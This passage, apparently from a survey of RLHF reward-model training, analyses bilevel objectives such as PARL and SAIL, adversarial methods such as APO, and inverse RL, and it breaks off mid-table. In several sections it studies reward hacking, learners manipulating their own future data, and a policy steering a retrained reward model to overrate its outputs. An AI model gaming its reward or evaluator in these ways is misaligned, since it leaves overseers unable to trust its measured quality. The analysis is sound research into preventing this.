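Third, some comparisons are harder to predict than others even for a perfect reward model, because people choose almost at random between responses of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69 for two responses with equal rewards and 0.19 for two responses three points apart. Fourth, gradient descent using the hypergradient can lower the average loss either by improving the predictions or by shifting the policy towards responses that are easier to compare. Alternating retraining can only improve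 the predictions, because it holds the pairs fixed while it refits the reward model.

The covariance formula for the response term shows how general the problem is. Suppose the reward model already matches people's true choice probabilities. The direct term is then zero, since no change in the scores would improve predictions on a fixed set of pairs. The expected loss on each pair equals the entropy $H$ of its label, which is the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. The hypergradient becomes

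$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\Big(H(y_1,y_2),\;\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y_1)+\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y_2)\Big).$$

This is generally not zero, so gradient descent moves a perfectly accurate reward model away from the truth.

### A two-answer example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people prefer the better one 90% of the time. The true difference in reward is then $\ln 9$, or about 2.20 points. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If the reward model scores the better answer $\delta$ points higher, the optimal policy gives that answer with probability $p=\sigma(\delta)$.

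The policy writes both responses in every pair. They differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. If they are identical, the label is a coin toss and costs $\ln 2$. The average loss is therefore

$$L(\delta)=\big[1-2p(1-p)\big]\ln 2+2p(1-p)\big[-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p)\big].$$

| | Score difference | Policy gives the better answer | Pairs with different answers | Loss on those pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
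| True reward | 2.20 | 90% | 18% | 0.325 | 0.627 |
| Lowest average loss | 1.10 | 75% | 37% | 0.397 | 0.582 |

Halving the score difference makes the predictions worse, but it also doubles the share of pairs whose labels can be predicted better than chance. The second effect is larger, so the reward model with the lowest loss understates the difference, and its policy gives the worse answer more often than it would under the true reward. A weaker KL penalty makes this worse. At $\beta=0.5$, a policy trained on the true reward would give the better answer 98.8% of the time, but one trained on the reward model with the lowest loss gives it only 79% of the time.

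Alternating retraining recovers the true reward difference of 2.20. In a fixed sample, pairs of identical answers add only a constant to the loss, and the loss on the remaining pairs is lowest at that difference. With enough labels, one round is sufficient from any policy that gives both answers. The accurate reward model is therefore performatively stable but not performatively optimal.

The bilevel objective does even worse from a bad starting point. Suppose the reward model initially scores the worse answer more than about 1.78 points above the better one. The policy then gives the better answer less than 14.5% of the time, and gradient descent makes it rarer. The reward model predicts most comparisons between different answers wrongly, so their average loss is higher than the $\ln 2$ of a coin toss, and the overall loss falls as these comparisons disappear. In the limit, the policy gives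 only the worse answer and the loss is $\ln 2$. This case matters most for overoptimization, because the worse answer is an exploit that the reward model strongly overrates.

Dropping identical pairs removes the effect in this example, because it leaves only one kind of comparison and the policy can't change the mix. It doesn't solve the problem in general, because language models rarely write the same response twice but often write two equally good ones, and the choice between those is also random.

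Suppose two answers are equally good and people prefer either of them to a third 90% of the time. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, accurate scores make the third answer 5% of the policy's outputs, and the average loss on pairs of different answers is 0.626. Scoring the third answer 1.02 points below the others, instead of the accurate 2.20, raises its share to 15% and lowers the loss to 0.574. The loss falls because more pairs include the third answer, and those pairs are easier to predict than pairs of equally good answers.

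A more general fix is to subtract the entropy $H$ from the loss on each pair. An accurate reward model then has zero excess loss on every pair, and no change in the policy can reduce it further. Developers would have to estimate $H$, perhaps by collecting several labels for each pair. This fix would also not prevent collapse, because a policy that always wrote the same response would have zero excess loss too.

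### Exploration and convergence in SAIL

When $\beta=1$ and the reference probabilities are equal, SAIL maximizes $-L$. The two-answer example therefore tests two claims that Ding and colleagues make about SAIL's objective.

They interpret the response term as exploration, and at the true reward it does make the outputs more varied. But exploration is useful for gathering information, and at the true reward the reward model has nothing left to learn. The term also favours pairs that the reward model already predicts confidently, whereas a search for information would favour uncertain ones. When the reward model is badly wrong, the term can reduce variety, as in the three-answer example, where it favoured more padding.

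Ding and colleagues also say that their procedure converges to the ground truth. In the example, however, the ground truth is not a maximum of the objective, and an algorithm that optimized the objective perfectly would give the better answer 75% of the time instead of 90%. A proof of convergence to a maximum would therefore not show that the maximum is accurate. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the unregularized objective is strongly concave only locally, meaning that it curves downward in every direction only in some regions.

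This problem probably affected SAIL's experiments less than the example suggests, because 60–70% of the training pairs in the chosen settings came from the original dataset. If 70% of the pairs in the two-answer example came from the reference policy, the reward model with the lowest loss would produce a policy that gives the better answer about 86% of the time.

### Incentives to shift one's own data

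Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raised the general form of this objection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, three years before PARL. Their main example is a recommender system that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it predicts better or because it drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if a learning algorithm behaves as though it were absent, and they tested which algorithms act on it.

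In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness in the other at the next step, which increases the error now and reduces it later. In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move, but the designers want the agent to consider only the current move.

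Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms almost never learned to manipulate later steps. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often learned to give up current performance to make later steps easier. The same happened with an outer loop that used policy gradients, when it added up rewards over more than one step.

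A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each move, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before.

Alternating retraining corresponds to the ordinary learner in these tests, while hypergradient descent deliberately adds the ability to look ahead. Selecting among trained reward models could add this ability unintentionally. Suppose developers run alternating retraining with many different settings and keep the reward model that best predicts preferences on its own policy's outputs. This selection is an outer loop that favours reward models whose policies produce easy comparisons, even though no single run computes a response term.

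Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of any manipulation goes to a different learner. It reduced manipulation to nearly the baseline level in both tests, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement, where cooperation reached 20%. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service.

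The equivalent for reward models would be to test each one on outputs from a policy trained on a different reward model. In the two-answer example, this would restore the true difference, because the reward model could no longer affect its own test. But it would give up the main aim of the bilevel formulation, which is to make the reward model accurate on outputs from the policy trained on it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes competition between forecasters instead. Suppose a decision-maker asks one forecaster how likely each of two actions is to succeed, then takes the action with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% and 25%, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it forecasts honestly, the decision-maker takes the 50% action and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for that action and 25% for the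 other, the decision-maker takes the other action. The outcome of that action is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson proves that this incentive disappears when each of two forecasters is scored on its own accuracy minus the other's. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains from causing it. In RLHF, developers could train two reward models to outpredict each other on the same policy's outputs. Hudson's experiments support the principle only in a toy environment.

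### Judging the reward model by the policy's worth

Another option is to change the upper level so that it measures the quality of the policy's outputs directly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, do this with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best response. The leader chooses the reward $r$, the follower is the policy that is optimal for it under a KL penalty, and the leader's goal is to maximize the user's utility $u$:

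$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[u(y)\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad 0\le r(y)\le B.$$

The best reward to train on is generally not $u$ itself. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, a policy trained on those values gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. A policy trained on scores of 0 and 3 instead gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, which raises the average utility to 1.69.

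Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward has only two levels, apart from ties. Every response whose utility is above a threshold scores $B$, and every response below it scores 0. The covariance formula explains why. Raising the score of a response $y$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes average utility by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\,\pi(y)\Big(u(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]\Big).$$

The reward model should therefore give the maximum score to every response whose utility is above the resulting policy's average, and the minimum score to every response below it. Finding this threshold takes samples from the reference policy and a simple numerical search, but no Hessian.

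This upper level does not favor easy comparisons. In the two-answer example, it assigns the better answer the maximum score, so the policy produces that answer more than 90% of the time for any $B$ above 2.20. The scores now counteract the KL penalty as far as the bound allows, and they no longer predict how strongly people prefer one response to another. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's KL from the reference is at most of order $B/\beta$, so $B$ now helps to limit exploitation.

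The experiments used a smoothed version of the two-level reward to steer 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models as they generated text, without training a policy. Published reward models stood in for the user's utility. The method had the highest average utility in all six combinations of dataset, model and steering method. In one of these, utility was 3.10 with the unshaped reward, 3.18 with a threshold at the reference policy's average and 3.37 with the anticipated threshold. Anticipating the policy's response therefore seems to have helped, at least by the measure the method optimizes.

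In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the shaped outputs at least as good as the unshaped ones in 67% of comparisons on average. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and the advantage may be small.

The result depends on how closely $u$ matches what people want. Suppose developers apply the method to the three-answer example and use the original flawed scores as the utility. With $\beta=0.5$ and $B=4$, which matches the spread of those scores, padding and flattery both receive the maximum reward and the plain answer receives zero. The plain answer's share then falls from 2.4% to 0.3%. Anticipating the policy makes the exploitation worse here because the upper level optimizes a flawed utility. Wang and colleagues caution that a misaligned reward model can produce a misaligned policy, and they call for carefully curated preference data.

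### Rewards tuned on held-out performance

When a task has a reliable test of success, that test can provide a better upper-level objective. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a small language model, the proposer, to write reward formulas. Each formula combines simple checks, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it follows the required format. They train a policy on each formula and use its success rate on held-out tasks as the proposer's reward. The proposer's update raises the probability of formulas whose policies did well, so it doesn't require differentiating through the policy's training.

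In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the final policy succeeded on 65% of tasks from categories it had not trained on. A policy trained only on success reached 30%, and one trained with the best hand-designed reward reached 56%. Adding a fixed reward for format raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 82.6% to 86.4%, but lowered it on the harder MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 55.9%. The learned formula raised accuracy on both, to 87.0% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

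Cheng and colleagues also compared ways of searching for formulas with the same budget. On GSM8K with a smaller policy, the trained proposer reached 79.2%, compared with 77.2% when GPT-4o revised the formulas and 76.5% for random search. Validation and test scores rose together, so the proposer did not seem to exploit peculiarities of the validation tasks. When they reversed the sign of the format check, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every formula requires a training run, so eight steps with eight formulas each take 64 runs.

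Some methods described as meta-learning measure performance differently. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a bilevel problem, but its algorithm's outer loop fits a correction to preference pairs with some regularization and trains no policy. The outer loop therefore does not reward making the pairs easier, but it also uses no information about how a policy will respond.

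In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measure success using the simulated environment or a known correct answer. Most conversations and essays have no such test, so developers would need people or another model to judge the outputs. Human judging takes a lot of work because each candidate reward requires judgements of a newly trained policy. A model judge reduces that work, but the outer loop may then select rewards whose policies exploit the judge. Developers could instead score the policy by the probability it assigns to a set of trusted answers, which requires no judge but still depends on those answers.

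Once a gold reward is used in the upper level, it is no longer an independent measure of quality, even if the policy never trains on it directly. To detect overoptimization, researchers would need another measure that neither level uses.

### Why the most accurate reward model may not teach best

An upper level that measures the policy's performance may favor a less accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Reward variance, the variance of these scores under the initial policy, sets a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises it tenfold. However accurate the reward model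 is, the same limit applies to the time needed to raise the gold reward.

An accurate reward model can still have low reward variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. It can rank every response correctly while giving nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve the policy than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one very good response much higher than the rest.

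They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a larger reward model that supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and existing responses. A sixth preserved the gold ranking exactly but compressed the differences in score. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the variance was 0.11 for the sixth model, 0.26 for the gold reward, and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five trained models.

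The perfectly accurate but compressed reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Six reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the compressed one was designed to separate accuracy from variance.

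The advantage of high variance may not last. With longer training on a learned reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Tuning a reward on held-out performance could therefore select one that improves policies quickly in short trials but works poorly in a long run. In ALFWorld, Cheng and colleagues trained the trial policies for 40 epochs and the final policy for 100, but the final results were still good.

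The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four published reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied between policies. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise accordingly.

### Who moves first

PARL, SAIL and the reward-shaping game all make the reward model the leader and the policy the follower. Other formulations reverse the roles. According to Wang and colleagues, one of these is STA-RLHF, which Makar-Limanov and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), both players are policies. One commits to a response, and the other sees it and tries to improve on it.

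Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that a Stackelberg solution assumes the follower makes a best response and, if several are equally good, that one of them has been selected. Real training only approximates this, because a policy rarely reaches its exact optimum and a reward model fitted to limited data may still have large errors.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the gradient for a policy that moves first. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's usual objective, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the parameters of the reward model after retraining on that policy's outputs. The policy's full gradient is

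$$\nabla_\theta J+\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J.$$

The first part of the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, accounts for the policy's influence on the next reward model. Computing this term exactly requires the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss, not of the policy's objective. Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient is equivalent to training the policy on an adjusted reward with the usual KL penalty. They argue that standard iterated RLHF, which omits the steering term, suffers from a failure they call alignment collapse.

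The order of moves matters a lot in the two-answer example. If the policy moves first, a reward model retrained with enough labels returns to the true difference of 2.20 for any policy that gives both answers, so the steering term is zero and the policy cannot gain by influencing the reward model. If the reward model moves first and the upper level measures its predictions, the incentive to distort the scores remains even with unlimited labels.

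The policy can steer the reward model when the reward model has too few labels, or too little capacity to fit every comparison, which is usually the case. The policy's choice of outputs then affects which errors remain after retraining. Because $J$ contains the learned score instead of the gold reward, a policy that follows the full gradient may learn to write responses that cause the next reward model to overrate the policy's outputs.

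## Reward models trained against the policy's own outputs

PARL and SAIL can favour an inaccurate reward model because their upper level measures how well the reward model predicts comparisons. The upper level can instead measure the probability the trained policy assigns to a set of trusted responses, known as golden answers. This change makes the bilevel and adversarial formulations the same problem and simplifies the hypergradient enough to compute it for a large language model.

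### When the two formulations coincide

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of golden answers to a prompt, and $\pi_r$ the policy that is optimal for the reward model $r_\phi$ under a KL penalty. The upper level maximizes $L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\log\pi_r(y)]$. Differentiating the closed-form solution, as in the calculation of the response term, and averaging over golden answers gives

$$\nabla_\phi L=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big]\Big).$$

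A gradient step raises the scores of golden answers and lowers the scores of the policy's own outputs.

The same update comes from an adversarial game. The highest value the policy can reach in its own objective is $\beta\log Z$, with $Z$ the normalizing constant of the closed-form solution. Up to a constant, $\beta L$ is the average score of the golden answers minus that value, so maximizing $L$ is equivalent to solving

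$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r_\phi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(y')\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reward model is trained to widen the score gap between golden answers and the policy's outputs, while the policy is trained to close that gap and stay near the reference policy.

The gradient accounts fully for the policy's response without a Hessian, because at the policy's optimum, a small change in the policy does not change its objective to first order. The policy can therefore be held fixed during each reward-model step, as in alternating retraining, and the step will still follow the exact hypergradient. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this equivalence for language models in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*.

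In the three-answer example, suppose the golden answer is always the plain one. Under the original scores with $\beta=0.5$, the gradient is about 1.95 for the plain answer's score, −1.94 for the padded answer's and −0.02 for the flattering answer's. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score for padding, whereas the bilevel objective based on predicting comparisons raised it. If the padded answer's score falls to 0, flattery rises to 24.4% of outputs and the gradient for its score becomes about −0.49, roughly 31 times as strong as before. So when correcting one exploit makes another more common, the gradient corrects the second more strongly, provided that the golden answers do not contain it.

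Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of features, such as length and the number of lists. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the feature's average in the golden answers minus its average in the policy's outputs. The weights stop changing when the averages match. An exploit is then no more common in the policy's outputs than in the golden answers, but only if the reward model has a feature that detects it. If 5% of the golden answers are padded, the best reward model still leaves 5% of the policy's outputs padded.

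The result depends on the policy reaching its closed-form optimum. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, study the same kind of likelihood problem for other generative models, with a reward that measures the distance between an output and the observed answer. When both the data and the model are normally distributed, they find an exact solution where the reward penalizes errors less if the data are noisier. In the general case, they use implicit differentiation. Language-model developers avoid that calculation by assuming that a policy trained for a limited time is close enough to $\pi_r$.

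### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning directly trains the policy to make the same demonstrations more probable. If a reward model could give any response any score, the two methods would have the same solution, because every policy that covers the same responses as the reference policy is optimal for some reward. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from the limits of the reward model or from how training uses the policy's own outputs.

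Li and colleagues use three responses to illustrate the effect of limiting the scores. All three are equally likely under the reference policy, but only one is a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning moves all the probability to the demonstration. If scores must lie between 0 and $R$, IRL gives the demonstration a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, this is 79%, which leaves 11% for each of the others. The limit preserves some of what the reference policy had learned, but it would also preserve some of its faults.

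Li and colleagues tested two algorithms. One trains a separate reward model and, in theory, alternates between updating it and updating the policy. In the experiments, this algorithm ran for a single round, with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. It beat supervised fine-tuning when scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had also selected the demonstrations. This result supports learning a reward from demonstrations, but it does not show whether updating the reward model repeatedly helps.

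The other algorithm expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as SAIL does. An earlier method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), is a special case of this algorithm and trains the policy to prefer each golden answer to an answer it wrote itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over six benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 61.0% when the model wrote new answers ten times during training. Two rounds of SPIN also reached 61.0%, so generating answers more often brought no clear benefit.

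Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the gap in the game's objective can grow without limit, so researchers usually replace it in the reward update with a function such as $\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y)-r_\phi(y')\big)$, where $y$ is a golden answer and $y'$ is an output of the policy. This gives the Bradley–Terry loss with the golden answer as the winner. Each pair still pushes the golden answer's score up and the policy output's score down, but pairs that the reward model already separates well have less effect.

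The replacement also breaks the exact equivalence with maximum likelihood. With unlimited data, a reward model refitted completely to one policy's outputs learns

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

If the policy already matches the golden answers, this reward is the same for every response, and the optimal policy for it is the reference policy. Training can therefore oscillate. Suppose every answer is either plain or padded, and padded answers make up 9% of the reference policy's outputs, 5% of the golden answers and 97% of the current policy's outputs. With $\beta=0.5$, one complete refit reduces padding to less than one output in a million, and the next raises it to nearly all outputs. Each refit multiplies the difference in log-odds from equilibrium by $-1/\beta$, so the swings grow whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

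Smaller reward updates and a store of old outputs should dampen these swings, but the reward model can also be updated too little. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single reward update per policy update can leave the reward noisy and open to hacking. The paper's method makes several reward updates for each policy update, draws on stored outputs and limits the size of the rewards.

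Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained both the reward model and the policy over several rounds. In a summarization task, their demonstrations were 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In each round, they trained a reward model to prefer these summaries to those of a 1-billion-parameter policy, then trained the policy with PPO. A GPT-4 model judged the policy's summaries against the larger model's, and the policy's win rate rose from 24% to 33%. The policy's scores from a separate reward model, trained on human comparisons, also rose over successive rounds.

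The experiment needed no new preference labels, but the larger model had learned from human preferences through RLHF, and its summaries passed some of that information to the smaller policy. The smaller policy might learn less, or something different, from human-written demonstrations.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy and UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Two rounds raised the policy's MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. The first column of results uses the fine-tuned model's own log-probabilities as scores.

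| RewardBench category | Fine-tuned model | Reward model after one round | Reward model after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

Average accuracy improved, but accuracy on safety fell to about the level of guessing. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the golden answers from the policy's outputs. If the dialogues contain few dangerous requests, or if the policy already handles those requests as the golden answers do, the reward model learns little about safety. The policy could then learn to exploit the reward model's errors on safety.

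### Refitting and the length exploit

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether adversarial updating removes an exploit. Its reward model uses only eight features of a response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, length, and measures of the response's topics. A logistic classifier learns to separate golden answers, written by GPT-5.1, from the outputs of the policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on those answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability that a response is golden.

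With the classifier frozen, the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the golden answers averaged 532. The initial classifier had learned to associate length with golden answers. By the end, it scored a randomly chosen policy output above a randomly chosen golden answer about 92% of the time. When the researchers refitted the classifier during training, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the classifier could barely distinguish them from golden answers.

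Refitting also improved quality. Excluding ties, the policy beat the original Qwen model in 85.8% of comparisons with refitting and 58.1% without it, compared with 79.0% for supervised fine-tuning alone. Refitting corrected a known exploit without new labels. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without it, so almost all of the benefit of refitting came from correcting the length exploit.

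Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Starting from the same fine-tuned Qwen model, direct training reached 73.8%, less than supervised fine-tuning alone. One explanation is that direct training raised the two scores past the point where they tracked quality, while the classifier rewarded only outputs that resembled the golden answers. The result did not hold for a Gemma policy, where direct training reached 75.9% and the refitted classifier 61.8%.

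One language model judged all these comparisons, and the researchers studied only one exploit in detail. The reward also used few features, so the policy had fewer ways to exploit it than it would a neural reward model that reads the whole response. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimization remains possible.

### Adversarial Preference Optimization

Golden answers alone give a reward model no reason to learn which of two ordinary responses people would prefer. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds human comparisons to the game. The method, APO, solves

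$$\min_{r_\phi}\,\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

subject to two constraints:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)<\eta_1,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)<\eta_2.$$

The first constraint is the usual limit on the policy's distance from the reference policy. In the second, $P$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $Q_\phi=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)$ is the reward model's prediction. The reward model may lower the policy's scores relative to the golden answers only while it still fits human preferences, so it resembles the pessimistic reward models that guard against the worst case.

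The two constraints use KL divergence in different directions because they draw on different data. Samples from the policy are enough to estimate the first. The second requires samples from the true preferences, and labelled comparisons provide these. Expanding it gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_\phi)=-H(P)-\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\log Q_\phi\big].$$

The entropy $H(P)$ does not depend on the reward model, and the remaining term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on human comparisons. The researchers turn the constraint into a penalty with weight $\beta_2$. They also replace the difference in average scores with a Bradley–Terry loss, for stability. The loss in practice is

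$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^{\mathrm{gold}})-r_\phi(x,y^{\pi})\big)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y^{\pi}$ is an output of the current policy, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser of a human comparison.

In each round, the policy first answers the prompts that have golden answers. Developers pair each output with the golden answer to the same prompt and train the reward model on these pairs and the human comparisons. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt in a separate set, and the new reward model scores them. Developers can use any standard method to train the policy with these scores. The next round pairs the same golden answers with the new policy's outputs.

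The loss also has a bilevel interpretation. Zeng, Viano and colleagues propose AIHF, whose upper level combines the likelihood of golden answers with the Bradley–Terry loss on human comparisons. Its practical reward update has the same form as APO's, apart from the weights. In their experiment, adding golden answers to the training data raised the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 71.2% to 72.6%. All of that gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

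### How APO differs from GANs and adversarial imitation

APO borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which developers have used mainly to generate images. A GAN trains a generator together with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real examples from generated ones. In the ideal solution, generated examples have the same distribution as real ones, so the discriminator does no better than chance. The discriminator's gradient can pass directly into an image generator because images are made of continuous values, but text consists of discrete tokens, so a language model needs reinforcement learning or another method that works from scores.

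APO's objective most resembles that of the Wasserstein GAN, which also compares average scores on real and generated examples. The Wasserstein GAN limits how quickly the score can change with the input, so the largest possible gap between the averages measures a distance between the two distributions. APO has no such limit and instead uses the human comparisons to restrain the scores, so its gap is not a true distance.

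Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, applies the idea to behaviour. Its discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. Human preferences don't constrain the discriminator, so it can use any difference between the two sources, including those unrelated to quality. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator provides no further training signal. In APO, human comparisons can still favour some responses over others at that point, so the policy could in principle surpass the golden answers.

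### Experiments on Helpful and Harmless data

The researchers tested APO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of dialogue responses. They used 20,000 prompts to train reward models and 66,000 others to train two policies, Alpaca and Alpaca2. Alpaca is a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Alpaca2 is a LLaMA-2 model that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way. Both have 7 billion parameters.

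GPT-4 wrote the golden answers. About 5,000 requests failed because the dialogues broke OpenAI's content rules, and the researchers filled these gaps with a few prewritten refusals. When GPT-4 only declined to help, they asked it to explain why, to get a more informative answer. For 1,700 prompts that still had no reply from GPT-4, they used the better response from the original dataset.

The evaluation measured a reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons and its calibration error, the average difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of human choices. The table includes four variants that change one part of the method.

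| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, first round, Alpaca outputs | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, first round, Alpaca2 outputs | 67.1% | 0.037 |
| APO, second round | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, third round | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Further training without golden answers | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| Difference in average scores instead of Bradley–Terry loss | 63.9% | 0.067 |
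| No human comparisons (GAIL) | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Third round, continued from earlier reward models | 64.2% | 0.093 |

The golden answers improved accuracy by about four percentage points but made the predicted probabilities less reliable. A plausible cause is that the golden answer was always labelled the winner, though people might sometimes prefer the policy's output.

Without human comparisons, accuracy fell to 56.6%, and the researchers judged the reward model too poor to train a policy. Recognizing GPT-4's answers is evidently a different task from predicting which of two other responses people prefer. The preference constraint is therefore essential here, although Zeng, Liu and colleagues obtained useful reward models on other data from demonstrations alone.

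The researchers then trained policies for one epoch with three methods. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt. RRHF trains it to rank responses by score, and DPO trains it on pairs selected by score. The scores in the next table come from a reward model trained on the whole dataset, which gave the original Alpaca 0.92 and the original Alpaca2 0.99. The last two columns give the trained policy's win and loss rates against the original Alpaca2, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

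| Training method | Alpaca score, ordinary reward model | Alpaca score, APO | Alpaca2 score, ordinary reward model | Alpaca2 score, APO | Alpaca2 wins and losses, ordinary reward model | Alpaca2 wins and losses, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 35.8%, 20.9% | 36.4%, 21.4% |
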